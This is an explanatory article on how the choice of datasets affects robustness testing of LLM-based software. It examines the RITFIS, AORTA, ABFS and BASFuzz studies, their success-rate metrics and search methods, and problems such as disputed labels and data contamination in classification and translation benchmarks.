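# Choosing representative datasets for testing the robustness of LLM-based software

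## What robustness tests measure, and the two kinds of language task

Robustness testing of LLM-based software checks whether a program built on a large language model (LLM) keeps giving correct answers when its input changes slightly. An LLM is a neural network, trained on very large amounts of text, that generates text in response to written requests. LLM-based software is a program that relies on an LLM for its main task. It includes the model, the prompt (the instructions that accompany each request), any documents the program looks up, and the ordinary code around the model.

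An online shop might use such a program to sort its email. A customer writes "I was charged twice for one order". The program adds an instruction to choose between billing, delivery and returns, the model outputs "billing", and a few lines of code forward the email to the billing desk. If another customer writes "I was billed twice for one order", or misspells "charged" as "chraged", that email should reach the billing desk too.

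Testers can't try every email that customers might send, so they take examples from public datasets, alter them and compare the software's answers to the original and altered versions. In *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models*, Hudson, Jit and colleagues (2024) reviewed OpenCompass, a popular collection of 76 benchmarks (datasets with a scoring rule). They found that 74 test whether models answer correctly and only one tests robustness. A robustness study therefore usually has to use datasets made for other purposes, and its results depend on which ones are chosen.

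Software engineers had a definition of robustness long before language models. The joint ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary, which SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* (2025) reproduces, defines it as the degree to which a system "can function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, turned this into a measurement of the difference between a learning system's correctness before and after its data or another component is disturbed. NIST, the US standards institute, prefers a wider definition, under which a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". For the shop, those circumstances would include new products and new kinds of customer as well as typos.

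Tests on altered dataset examples check more narrowly whether the software keeps the correct answer when the input changes slightly. Some researchers measure only whether the answer stays the same. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, include both performance and consistency in their definition. A model can be consistent but perform badly, for example by wrongly sending every version of the double-charge email to the returns desk.

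### One test from start to finish

Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give an example from financial news in *RITFIS*, a framework for testing LLM-based software. They prompt the model to label a text and state its confidence in each label. The text is "Net sales in 2007 are expected to be 10% up on 2006." This unaltered example is the seed input. Rising sales are good news, so we treat "positive" as the correct label.

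The testing program now looks for a perturbation, a small change to the input that should not change the correct answer. Suppose it replaces "expected" with "forecast" and sends the new sentence to the model under test. (Several papers confusingly call this model the "threat model", although it is the target of the attack.) The model still outputs "positive", but its confidence drops from 95% to 70%. The testing program keeps that replacement and also replaces "sales" with "revenues", and the model's answer changes to "neutral".

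To judge that output, the tester needs an oracle, the rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Here the rule is simply that a changed label is a failure, but a good rule is often harder to find. Barr, Harman and colleagues survey how software engineers have tried to find one in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes two kinds of oracle error: a miss, where the tester passes a program that did something wrong, and a false alarm, where the tester fails a program that behaved properly.

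False alarms in robustness tests often come from the perturbation. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review that praised "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler, a method that swaps words for supposed synonyms, turned this into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, and the oracle recorded a failure, although most readers would also call the altered text negative. The paper also gives an example of a genuine failure, in which a negative review advised readers to "skip the film" and the label flipped to positive when "film" became "films".

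*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a perturbation only if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing the model needs to answer. An LLM judged a sample of the typos, paraphrases and formatting changes, and human experts labeled the riskiest kinds. The crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. The synonym swaps that Morris and colleagues examined preserved meaning much less well. On a five-point scale, where 4 meant agreement that the meaning had survived, human raters gave TextFooler an average of 3.28 and a rival method, GeneticAttack, 2.70.

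### The search in symbols

*TextAttack* (2020), a toolkit whose design RITFIS largely follows, divides a test of this kind into four parts: a goal that defines success, a way to produce altered versions, constraints that rule some of them out, and a search method that chooses what to try next. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *BASFuzz*, a later testing method, write the whole problem as a search for the smallest change that alters the output. In slightly simplified notation:

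find the I′ in C(I) that minimises Δ(I, I′), subject to F(I′) ≠ F(I)

I is the original input, prompt and seed text together, and I′ is an altered version of it. C(I) is the set of altered versions that the constraints allow. Δ(I, I′) measures how far the two inputs differ, for instance by the share of words replaced. F is the model under test, so F(I) and F(I′) are its outputs for the original and altered inputs. The search should return the version closest to I among those in C(I) that change the output.

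If each of the twelve words in the sales sentence has ten possible replacements, there are about three trillion versions, too many for any program to check. Search methods therefore take shortcuts. A common one is to hide each word in turn, measure how much the model's performance drops, and start by replacing the words that affect it most. Many searches stop at the first failure, so the change they return is small but not provably the smallest. If a search finds no failure, a failing version may still exist.

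The formula also depends on the original answer being right. Morris and colleagues include this condition in their definition and perturb only inputs that the model answers correctly. Without this filter, a model that mislabels the seed but labels the altered version correctly would satisfy F(I′) ≠ F(I), and the tester would count an improvement as a failure.

### Success rate and change rate

Two numbers summarise the results over a dataset. The success rate is N_suc / N, where N is the number of seed inputs and N_suc the number for which the search found a perturbed version that the oracle counts as a failure. Papers often call it "testing effectiveness". "Success" belongs to the tester, so a high rate is bad news for the software. The change rate is the share of words altered, averaged over the successful cases:

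change rate = (1 / N_suc) × the sum of (words replaced ÷ words in the text)

Suppose the search succeeds on four of ten seed inputs, a success rate of 40%. If those four texts have 10, 20, 25 and 40 words, and the search replaced 1, 1, 2 and 2 words, the shares replaced are 10%, 5%, 8% and 5%, and the change rate is their average, 7%. The change rate excludes the six seeds on which the search failed, so a method that succeeds only on the most fragile inputs can appear to need smaller changes than one that also succeeds on harder inputs. The rate also depends on what counts as the text. One replaced word is 8.3% of the twelve-word sales sentence, but 2.5% if the 28 words of the RITFIS prompt are also counted.

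A success rate of 40% means that a program tried many versions of each request, using the model's answers to choose the next version, and found a failing version for 40% of the requests. It does not measure how often ordinary requests fail, because a customer sends one email without searching for wording that makes the sorter fail.

The success rate depends heavily on how hard the program searches for changes that make the model fail. In the BASFuzz experiments, Xiao and colleagues tested one model, Yi-1.5, on one dataset of news items, and the success rate was 2.2% with a simple greedy search and 78.2% with their own search method. The limits on which changes the program can make matter as much. When Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened the constraints on meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

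Studies that apply changes without searching for the worst one report much lower figures. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models film reviews in 24 variants each, with paraphrases, stray characters and different settings. Depending on the model, all 24 answers agreed for 81% to 94% of the reviews, so at least one answer differed for 6% to 19%. BASFuzz, using other models and another set of film reviews, found failures for 69% to 89% of the seeds. The two results are not strictly comparable because the models and data differ, but one would expect a gap that wide between trying a fixed list of variants and searching for a bad one. Romanou and colleagues, who also did not search, took the most damaging perturbation in each of four groups and averaged the losses over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Of two commercial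 models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.58% and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.13%.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes adversarial robustness, which is one minus the greatest risk that any permitted attack can cause, from stability, which is how little the output shifts under small changes. A success rate relates to adversarial robustness. Someone who runs a shop will mostly care about stability, unless customers have a reason to fool the sorter.

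### Closed answers and open answers

Sorting email is a natural language understanding (NLU) task because the answer comes from a small fixed set. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests 41 models on a similar task, sorting 500 requests by what the user wants. Among the models that did this reasonably well, putting the requests in lower case made no measurable difference, while typos reduced performance the most.

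Suppose the shop also uses the program to translate its suppliers' contracts. This task is natural language generation (NLG), where the answer is free text with many acceptable forms. Errors can be subtle and expensive. In an example from BASFuzz, slightly rewording the input led the software to translate permission to end a contract as an obligation to end it.

The division between understanding and generation tasks is older than LLMs. Researchers used to build separate models for separate tasks, and they grouped their benchmarks the same way. GLUE, from 2018, brought together nine English understanding tasks, and GEM, from 2021, did something similar for generation tasks such as summarisation. A single LLM now does both kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues point out that it receives every task as a prompt and completes it by generating text. This includes classification, where the generated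 text may be just a label such as "billing".

In practice, the two kinds of task differ in how testers check the answer. With a closed answer, a line of code can compare two labels. With an open answer, the condition F(I′) ≠ F(I) is nearly useless, because "Expect your refund by Friday" and "You will have your money back by Friday" are different strings but equally good replies. Testers therefore need a measure of difference and a threshold for failure. BASFuzz uses BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and short phrases between a translation and a reference translation from 0 to 1, and counts a score below 0.2 as a failure. BLEU is quick to compute, but it can give a low score to a faithful translation in unusual words and a high score to one that omits a "not".

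Hudson and colleagues observe that checking free text is itself a language understanding problem. They add that a customer service reply can be accurate and still wrong because it is rude. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, says that even human labellers may not agree on what "correct" means for open-ended answers.

Some tasks fall between the two kinds. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model writes out a solution in its own words, but only the final number is checked. The length of the answer matters less than whether a simple rule can check it. A study restricted to closed answers gives fairly reliable results but shows little about translations, summaries or replies, which make up much of what people use LLMs for. That is a reason to include both kinds, even though judgments of open answers are less reliable.

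### Two claims, and three meanings of "representative"

Researchers use dataset results to support two different claims. One is that testing method A finds more failures than method B. The other is that a given piece of software is robust in use.

The first often takes more than arithmetic. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is about attempts to draw harmful output from AI systems, but its argument applies to any success rate. A score of 65% shows that one method is better than another with 40% only if both numbers estimate the same thing. Otherwise, it is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but under looser rules about which synonyms were close enough. When Morris and colleagues applied the same rules to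 both, GeneticAttack's search did better. Smaller mismatches are common because each study tends to write its own code for typos and paraphrases. *perturber* (2026), a shared catalogue of 68 perturbations, is an attempt to fix that.

The claim about software in use needs external validity as well as a fair comparison. External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test, and the task is one of those conditions. Across six datasets of very different difficulty, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that a model's performance on a task accounted for 92.4% of the variation in how consistently it answered. They conclude that models are already dependable on tasks they have mastered. This conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because their variants were mild and they tested no closed commercial models. Their finding still implies that a tester can learn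 little from a good result on easy film reviews about how the same model will do on a harder task.

Accuracy alone is also not enough to decide which model to use for a given job. In the study of 41 models, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean requests, but typos lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's.

Authors often defend their choice of datasets by calling them representative, which can mean at least three things. A dataset may be typical of a family of tasks, as translation is a typical generation task. A set of datasets may cover the variety within a family, such as short and long texts or languages with different grammars. Or the test inputs may match the proportions of actual use, so that a kind of request that makes up a tenth of the traffic also makes up a tenth of the test. BASFuzz, by Xiao and colleagues, uses the word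 in the first two senses, for translation as a task and for the linguistic diversity of its translation data. NIST uses the third sense when it asks that accuracy tests use data "representative of conditions of expected use".

Variety is the most useful of the three for comparing two testing methods, since it shows whether one method's lead holds when the text or language changes. The proportions hardly matter for that comparison, but they matter a great deal for estimating how often the shop's software will fail its customers. For that estimate, a tester needs an operational profile, which lists the kinds of request the program receives and the probability of each. Public datasets do not include one for the shop, and Terragni notes that the classic benchmarks rarely match the setting in which the software will run.

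## Testing on text classification alone: RITFIS and ABFS

In 2024 and 2025, Mingxuan Xiao and colleagues at Hohai University in China published three related studies that tested LLMs only on classification tasks. RITFIS, the framework behind the sales example above, adapts to LLMs 17 testing methods that were designed for older, smaller language classifiers. *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing* (2024) introduces a similar framework, AORTA, and a new search method, ABS. *ABFS* (2025) proposes another search method, also called ABFS. All three studies use the same three datasets. Because the type of task hardly varies, the studies are useful for seeing how much a result depends on the dataset.

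### The datasets and the reasons for choosing them

Financial Phrasebank holds about 4,840 sentences from English-language news about companies listed on the Helsinki stock exchange. People with knowledge of finance labelled each one positive, negative or neutral. AG's News consists of headlines with short descriptions, which the model must sort into world, sports, business and science/technology. MR has 10,662 extracts from professional critics' film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, each labelled positive or negative.

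Xiao and colleagues chose these datasets because texts from different domains differ in grammar, conventions and terminology, and because the three cover different text lengths and numbers of labels. The datasets do vary, but within a narrow range. Journalists and critics wrote all the texts, in English, and two of the three tasks are sentiment classification. The financial sentences average about 25 words and the news items about 47, and the film reviews are supposedly shorter than both. An email from an angry customer can easily be longer than any of these and contain more spelling mistakes.

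Another stated reason is that classification is the basis of many other language tasks. In AORTA, Xiao and colleagues add three practical reasons: a label gives a precise result, a tester can watch the model's confidence drop as words change, and earlier researchers used the same datasets on older classifiers. These are good reasons to use classification for comparing search methods. The papers don't test the claim about other tasks and only suggest that the methods would extend to text generation with small modifications. The later BASFuzz paper, also by Xiao and colleagues, reports that existing methods generally become less effective on generation tasks.

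ABFS and AORTA also use 1,000 random seeds per experiment and justify that number as enough to make the results representative. A random sample of that size represents its source dataset to within about three percentage points, but it can't include kinds of text that the dataset lacks.

### How the results move with the dataset

In RITFIS, Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-2-70b, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, with five of the 17 methods. PWWS, like TextFooler, replaces influential words with synonyms. TextBugger also starts with the most influential words, and alters or replaces them. CheckList makes changes that test particular language skills, and StressTest adds distractions and random noise. The table gives the methods' success rates on Llama-2-70b, in per cent, from both RITFIS and ABFS, for which the group ran the same methods again.

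| Method | Financial, RITFIS | Financial, ABFS | AG's News, RITFIS | AG's News, ABFS | MR, RITFIS | MR, ABFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2 | 88.9 | 48.1 | 38.4 | 63.8 | 49.0 |
| PWWS | 65.9 | 83.2 | 51.9 | 56.5 | 74.1 | 51.0 |
| TextBugger | 63.9 | 81.0 | 53.9 | 33.6 | 65.9 | 41.7 |
| CheckList | 40.2 | 37.8 | 8.1 | 13.0 | 23.8 | 21.2 |
| StressTest | 39.9 | 46.9 | 4.2 | 9.6 | 11.9 | 30.5 |

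In RITFIS, StressTest found a failure for 39.9% of the financial texts and 4.2% of the AG's News items. Someone who had tested only on AG's News would have concluded that this kind of noise hardly affects Llama-2-70b. PWWS had the highest success rate on the financial texts and the film reviews, and TextBugger had the highest on AG's News. PWWS's lead on the financial texts was only 0.7 points, too small to be meaningful with 1,000 seeds.

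The size of a method's advantage also varies by dataset. PWWS beat StressTest by 26 points on the financial texts, 48 on AG's News and 62 on MR. PWWS did better partly because it queried the model more, between 450 and 700 times for each failure it found, compared with about three times for StressTest.

### Does text length explain the differences?

Xiao and colleagues attribute the pattern to text length, with success rates falling as a dataset's texts get longer. For example, TextFooler succeeded on about 64% of MR, which has the shortest texts, and 48% of AG's News, which has the longest. Length could plausibly matter, since a long text has more words left to support the right label after one or two have changed. But it isn't decisive, because TextFooler, CheckList and StressTest all did best on the financial texts, even though MR's texts are shorter. StressTest succeeded on the financial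 texts more than three times as often as on MR.

Xiao and colleagues repeat the explanation in AORTA, using StressTest as the example. They give its success rate as 70.9% on the financial texts and 13.5% on AG's News. The first figure doesn't match their table, in which StressTest averages 42.5% on the financial texts across five models.

Comparing only the lengths of the texts is also a problem, because these searches can change words anywhere in the input, including the prompt. AORTA's prompt for MR is about 85 words long. With a prompt of that length, an average financial sentence becomes an input of roughly 110 words, and an average news item becomes one of 132. The news input is then only a fifth longer, although the news item is nearly twice as long as the sentence.

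The prompt's length also lowers the change rate. ABFS's rate of about 1% on the financial texts is roughly one replaced word per input. Some of the replaced words may also be in the prompt, which an online shop writes itself. Failures caused by those replacements are useful to whoever writes the prompt, but no customer's email could cause them. The success rates don't separate these failures from those caused by changes to the text being classified.

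Results on the other models cast further doubt on the length explanation. AORTA and ABFS cover five models, all from 2023 or early 2024, so the success rates don't show how current models would perform. On four of the five, PWWS succeeded more often on the financial texts than on AG's News, as the explanation predicts. On Yi-34b, however, it succeeded on 61.7% of the financial texts and 73.7% of the longer news items. TextFooler, TextBugger and ABFS also succeeded more often on the news items with that model.

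The type of question may matter more than length. A sports story usually contains several words that indicate its topic, while the tone of a financial sentence can depend on one verb. These experiments can't separate the two effects, because datasets that differ in length also differ in subject, question and number of labels. Comparing short and long items within one dataset would be a better test.

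The choice of dataset even affects which model looks more robust. Of the five models, Yi-34b had the lowest attack success rate with PWWS on the financial texts and the highest on AG's News. Mistral-7b had the highest rate on the financial texts (96.8%) and the lowest on AG's News (44.2%). A bank and a news agency that each tested on its own kind of text would choose different models, and each choice might be right for those texts.

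That ranking depends in turn on how much rewriting the tester allows. With Mistral-7b on AG's News, ABS succeeded on 98.1% of seeds and changed 9.1% of the words, while ABFS succeeded on 43.4% and changed only 0.8%. So Mistral-7b often withstood very small changes to news items but almost never larger ones.

### The same methods, run again

The results for Llama-2-70b in ABFS differ a good deal from those in RITFIS. TextFooler's success rate is about 10 points lower in ABFS on AG's News and 15 points lower on MR, but 24 points higher on the financial texts. Chance is an unlikely cause, since two runs with 1,000 seeds each should rarely differ by more than four or five points. AORTA's success rates for the five older methods are identical to those in ABFS to three decimal places, so the two papers evidently report the same runs, and AORTA can't serve as an independent check.

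The papers do describe some differences in set-up:

- ABFS used Llama-2-70b-chat, the version tuned for conversation. RITFIS gives the model only as Llama-2-70b.
- ABFS averages three runs of each experiment. RITFIS mentions no repeats.
- AORTA leaves out seeds that the model already gets wrong. RITFIS mentions no such filter and divides by all 1,000 seeds.
- AORTA gives its full prompt for MR, and RITFIS only an example of 28 words. The real RITFIS prompt must have been longer, because its change rates on the financial texts are too low for an input that short.

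The filter could shift the results a lot, but it can't produce this pattern alone, because it would move the rates on all three datasets in the same direction. Leaving out the wrongly answered seeds would raise the rates if RITFIS counted those seeds as unsuccessful tests, and lower them if it counted them as successes. The different model versions, or different prompts, could have raised some rates and lowered others. Neither later paper discusses the discrepancy, so its cause remains unclear.

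The top-ranked older method also changed on two of the three datasets. In the second set of runs, TextFooler overtook PWWS on the financial texts and PWWS overtook TextBugger on AG's News, while PWWS stayed first on MR. But TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger beat CheckList and StressTest on every dataset in both sets of runs.

This matters for the main claim in ABFS, that the new method finds more failures than the old ones. Xiao and colleagues report an average success rate of 74.4% for ABFS and 68.2% for PWWS, over five models and three datasets. This six-point advantage is smaller than the unexplained shifts between the papers. On Llama-2-70b, one of the older methods scored slightly higher than ABFS on each of the three datasets, and the advantage comes from the other four models.

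### When the perturbation changes the meaning

ABFS opens with a news text about rising stock markets "boosting investor optimism about economic prospects". After a few changes, including replacing "boosting" with "dampening", OpenAI's o1-preview switched its label from positive (95% confidence) to negative (70% confidence). Xiao and colleagues call this an error and warn that it could lead investors to sell when they shouldn't.

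But "dampening" means nearly the opposite of "boosting". The altered text describes rising markets and falling optimism, and a careful reader might call it negative, mixed, or odd. The test's requirement that the model keep answering "positive" is hard to justify, and the model's lower confidence seems sensible.

ABFS itself criticizes the techniques used in the example, which were deleting characters, inserting symbols and replacing words. It says "they contradict the core objective of robustness testing", because the overall meaning should not change. It treats this as a weakness of existing methods that its own method is supposed to correct.

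ABFS does so only in part. It takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, keeps the 25 candidates most similar to the original word and limits how many words may change. WordNet doesn't group opposites together, so ABFS should not normally make the "dampening" swap itself. It could still pick a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, because it checks whether the word is a noun or a verb but not which meaning the sentence uses.

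The paper's quality measures, change rate and perplexity, wouldn't reveal such a mistake because neither measures whether the meaning survived. Perplexity uses a language model to measure fluency, and a lower score means more fluent text. Swapping "boosting" for "dampening" changes one word and leaves the sentence fluent, so it would score well on both. Xiao and colleagues prefer these measures to human judgment because other researchers can reproduce them more easily.

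The opening example in AORTA is more convincing. The search replaced "want" with "hope" and "debates" with "discussions", and ChatGPT's label changed from negative to positive. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge the risk of false alarms and count grammatical errors to gauge it. They found 5.9 per test case for ABS and 8.7 for StressTest. Most ABS test cases have only a word or two changed, so many of those errors were probably already in the input. Grammar checks also miss changes that reverse a sentence's meaning but leave it fluent.

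A high transfer rate between models is ambiguous for the same reason. Of the altered news items from ABFS that made Llama-2-13b fail, 82.4% also made Llama-2-70b fail. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share weaknesses, but the alterations may also have changed the items' meaning, in which case any competent model should change its answer. Only human readers could tell how many of the shared failures have each cause. Many cases may be doubtful, since most of TextFooler's successes disappeared when Morris and colleagues tightened its rules on meaning and grammar.

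### What old public datasets bring with them

All three datasets appeared between 2005 and 2015, for use with much weaker classifiers. Their age matters more for claims about a model's robustness than for quick comparisons of search methods, but it affects both.

One difficulty is that some labels are disputed. Five to eight annotators labelled each sentence in Financial Phrasebank by the effect they expected the news to have on the share price. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (Vamvourellis and Mehta, 2025) reports that the annotators agreed unanimously on only 2,262 of the 4,845 sentences. For another 627, 50% to 65% of them chose the majority label. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a macro F1 score of 0.895 on the unanimous sentences and 0.561 on those 627. (Macro F1 gives each label equal weight and has a maximum of 1.) *FinSentLLM* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with GPT-5, which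 chose the official label for 93.5% of the unanimous sentences and 80.7% when the disputed ones were included.

Some of the disputed labels reflect real ambiguity rather than mistakes, but that is just as much of a problem for a robustness test. If human readers are split between "neutral" and "positive", a small change in wording may justify switching labels, yet the oracle will count the switch as a failure. Judging by the number of sentences it reports, ABFS appears to have drawn its seeds from the full set, including the disputed sentences. This might partly explain the high success rates on the financial texts. Reporting results separately for unanimous and disputed sentences would be an easy way to check.

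MR has a different weakness. Its labels come from the star rating of the whole review, so an extract in which the critic complains about the ending of a film they otherwise liked can be labelled "positive".

Public datasets may also be in the training data of the models that researchers test on them, a problem called data contamination. According to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025), it can happen in the first round of training, in later fine-tuning or after release. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that one training corpus contained 58.2% of the items in the Winograd Schema Challenge, an old public set of pronoun puzzles, and that others, including the widely used Pile, contained around 30%. Developers rarely publish their models' training data, so testers have to look for indirect signs of contamination. *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) checks whether the model can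 reproduce items from the dataset.

A comparison by Vamvourellis and Mehta gives a rough indication of how much familiarity with Financial Phrasebank raises a model's score. It included two small classifiers, FinBERT-Prosus, which had trained on 3,101 sentences from the dataset, and FinBERT-Tone, which had trained on sentences from analysts' reports. On the sentences whose labels were unanimous, FinBERT-Prosus scored 0.962 and FinBERT-Tone 0.897. On the most disputed sentences the gap was far wider, 0.722 to 0.436, perhaps because FinBERT-Prosus had learned the annotators' habits. The gap isn't a clean measurement of contamination, since news and analysts' reports also differ in style, and an LLM that trained on the sentences once among trillions of words would probably gain less.

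In robustness tests, contamination could make a model look more or less robust than it would on new text. A model that has memorised a seed may answer the original correctly but fail on an altered version, which makes it look less robust. If it recognises the altered version too, it may look more robust. Xiao and colleagues generate new variants during each test, partly to avoid such leaks from ready-made sets of altered texts. This gives limited protection, because their seeds are still public and a typical variant differs from its seed by only a few words. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments in which training on masked or otherwise altered test items raised scores almost as much as training on clean data of the same kind.

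The texts are also short and well edited, and each has only one label. Even so, when Vamvourellis and Mehta sorted the financial sentences by reading difficulty, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.853 on the easiest quarter to 0.732 on the hardest. None of the three datasets contains the kind of message an email sorter might receive from a customer who complains about a double charge, asks where a parcel is and wants to return a third item, all in one misspelled paragraph.

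## Adding translation: the six datasets of BASFuzz

In AORTA, Xiao and colleagues defended testing on classification alone, partly on the grounds that a classifier has to judge a text precisely, which demands high robustness. Nine months later, in September 2025, several of the same researchers added translation in BASFuzz. There, Xiao and colleagues argue that methods made for classification are poorly suited to testing software that writes free text. BASFuzz is a form of fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of automatically altered inputs to find the ones that make it fail.

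Part of the BASFuzz paper's case is that people ask LLM-based software for free text, such as translations or replies in a conversation, more often than for labels. The paper cites research on translation and dialogue software rather than usage figures, though the claim is hardly controversial.

Open answers can also fail in more ways. If the shop's email sorter has three labels, it can mislabel an email in only two ways. A translated contract can leave out a condition, swap the buyer and the seller, or turn a permission into an obligation, as in the earlier BASFuzz example. An awkward sentence from a supplier can cause such an error without anyone attacking the software. The shop may notice the error only after it has relied on the translation.

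For the last part of the case, Xiao and colleagues report experiments in which existing methods lost between 14% and 85% of their effectiveness when they moved from classification to translation. ABS, the search method from AORTA, lost 14%, with its mean success rate falling from 73.3% to 62.9%, and ABFS lost 18%. The 85% loss came from GreedyFuzz, a simple method that the group wrote for this study as a comparison, whose mean success rate fell from 33.1% to 4.9%.

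### Three language pairs and three sets of labels

The translation data come from WMT16, the 2016 round of a long-running machine translation competition. Each item pairs a sentence with a reference translation. Xiao and colleagues chose translation because it has no fixed set of answers and small input changes affect it strongly. They chose WMT16 because researchers use it widely and its sentences vary in structure and topic.

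BASFuzz uses three language pairs, all into English, and gives a linguistic reason for each. Czech words change form a great deal, German has complex grammar and long compound words, and Russian differs from English in word order. These features make both translation and testing harder. For example, a dictionary lists words in their basic form, so a program that replaces a Czech noun with a synonym may give the synonym the wrong ending.

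The other three datasets are Financial Phrasebank, AG's News and MR, which the group had already used in its earlier studies. They represent specialist language, topic classification and sentiment analysis, respectively. Their role is smaller than before because four of the five research questions in BASFuzz concern translation. Only the fifth uses classification, to test whether the method still works on another type of task.

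### How the search works

Suppose the shop wants to translate the German sentence "Der Lieferant kann den Vertrag kündigen" ("The supplier can terminate the contract"). BASFuzz joins it to a prompt such as "Please translate the following German sentence into English:" and treats the whole as one input. It leaves very common words such as "the" and "der" unchanged, because changing them tends to damage the grammar without affecting the meaning much.

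It then hides each remaining word in turn, as many search methods do, and ranks the words by importance, starting with those whose absence most lowers the translation's BLEU score (its overlap with the reference).

Substitutes come from the Open Multilingual WordNet, which links word meanings across dozens of languages. An English WordNet would be little help with a Czech sentence. BASFuzz looks up synonyms ("render" or "interpret" for "translate"), near-synonyms ("fault" for "error") and broader or narrower terms ("car" for "vehicle"). Broader and narrower terms are a questionable choice for a robustness test, because they change the sentence's meaning. If "car" replaces "vehicle" in the source, a good translation should change too, and will no longer match a reference that mentions a vehicle.

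An embedding filter then narrows the list. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings should have similar numbers. BASFuzz computes one for the original word and one for each candidate, and keeps the ten candidates closest to the original by cosine similarity:

sim(w, s) = (v_w · v_s) / (|v_w| × |v_s|)

Here v_w and v_s are the embeddings of the original word w and the candidate s. The filter is meant to remove words that the dictionary relates to the original but that don't fit the sentence, but the formula compares the two words without their context. The German word "Bank" can mean a bench or a bank, and its candidates get the same scores whichever meaning the sentence uses. The filter also sets no minimum similarity, so a word with ten or fewer candidates keeps them all.

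BASFuzz uses beam search, which keeps several versions of the input after each replacement and tries the next replacement in all of them. A greedy search keeps only the best version, so it can get stuck when no single further change helps, even though a less promising earlier choice would have led to a failure. Beam search avoids some of these dead ends. BASFuzz keeps between two and six versions and adjusts the number according to how much their scores differ.

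Simulated annealing, a technique named after the slow cooling of metal, adds some randomness. The idea is to accept some unpromising versions early on, in case they lead somewhere better, and to become stricter as the search goes on. BASFuzz accepts a new version with probability p:

p = 1 if ΔL > 0

p = exp(ΔL / T) if ΔL ≤ 0

L is the negative BLEU score, so ΔL is how far the score has fallen since the original input. T is the "temperature", which starts at 1 and drops slowly. After t rounds it is 1 / (1 + 0.3 × ln(1 + t)).

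Suppose the original translation scores 0.60. A version that scores 0.45 has a ΔL of 0.15, so BASFuzz always accepts it. A version that scores 0.65 improves the translation, the opposite of what a tester wants, and its ΔL is −0.05. BASFuzz still accepts it 95% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 91% of the time after 20 rounds, when the temperature is about 0.52. With these settings, the rule rejects very little. It also compares each version with the original input rather than the previous version, so a version that undoes most of the progress can be accepted automatically.

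To preserve its progress, BASFuzz carries the best version found so far into the next round with a probability of at least 90%. It fills the other places by a random draw that favours low BLEU scores. The search ends when a translation scores below 0.2 or when there are no more words to try.

Xiao and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, testing on one model, Microsoft's Phi-4. Without annealing, the success rate fell by 6.6 to 7.9 points, depending on the language. They attribute this to annealing making the search explore more widely. That is a surprisingly large effect for a rule that can only discard versions and discards so few, unless removing it also changed the random draw. Without the embedding filter, the rate fell by 2.0 to 5.8 points.

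### Results by testing method

Xiao and colleagues tested five open models: Mistral-7B, Phi-4, InternLM2.5-20B, Yi-1.5-34B and Llama-3-70B. For each experiment, they drew 1,000 seeds at random from a dataset. They ran every experiment six times and averaged the results.

The BASFuzz paper compares its method with ABS, ABFS, GreedyFuzz and three earlier methods for attacking translation models: Seq2Sick, VFA and MORPHEUS, which changes the inflections of words. These three don't apply directly to classification, so TextFooler and PWWS replace them for that task. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the five models.

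| Method | Czech | German | Russian | Mean, translation | Financial | AG's News | MR | Mean, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASFuzz | 75.3 | 81.7 | 76.1 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| MORPHEUS | 71.6 | 73.2 | 72.3 | 72.4 | – | – | – | – |
| ABS | 60.0 | 68.1 | 60.6 | 62.9 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| ABFS | 58.0 | 63.1 | 54.8 | 58.7 | 72.4 | 69.7 | 71.6 | 71.2 |
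| VFA | 54.3 | 63.4 | 57.8 | 58.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Seq2Sick | 47.5 | 48.9 | 52.5 | 49.6 | – | – | – | – |
| TextFooler | – | – | – | – | 69.7 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 67.9 |
| PWWS | – | – | – | – | 68.2 | 63.7 | 66.9 | 66.3 |
| GreedyFuzz | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 38.6 | 26.5 | 34.1 | 33.1 |

The abstract of BASFuzz gives its effectiveness as 90.335%, which is the highest result among the 15 combinations of language and model, achieved for German to English on Llama-3-70B. The lowest was 64.6%, for Czech on Phi-4. The mean of 77.7% is a fairer summary.

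BASFuzz had the highest success rate in all 30 combinations of dataset and model. Its lead over MORPHEUS was 17 percentage points for German on InternLM2.5 but only 0.012 points for Russian on Mistral-7B, which is less than one seed across six runs of 1,000 seeds each. The Russian result on Mistral-7B is also the only one of BASFuzz's 15 translation success rates that the results table doesn't mark as statistically significant.

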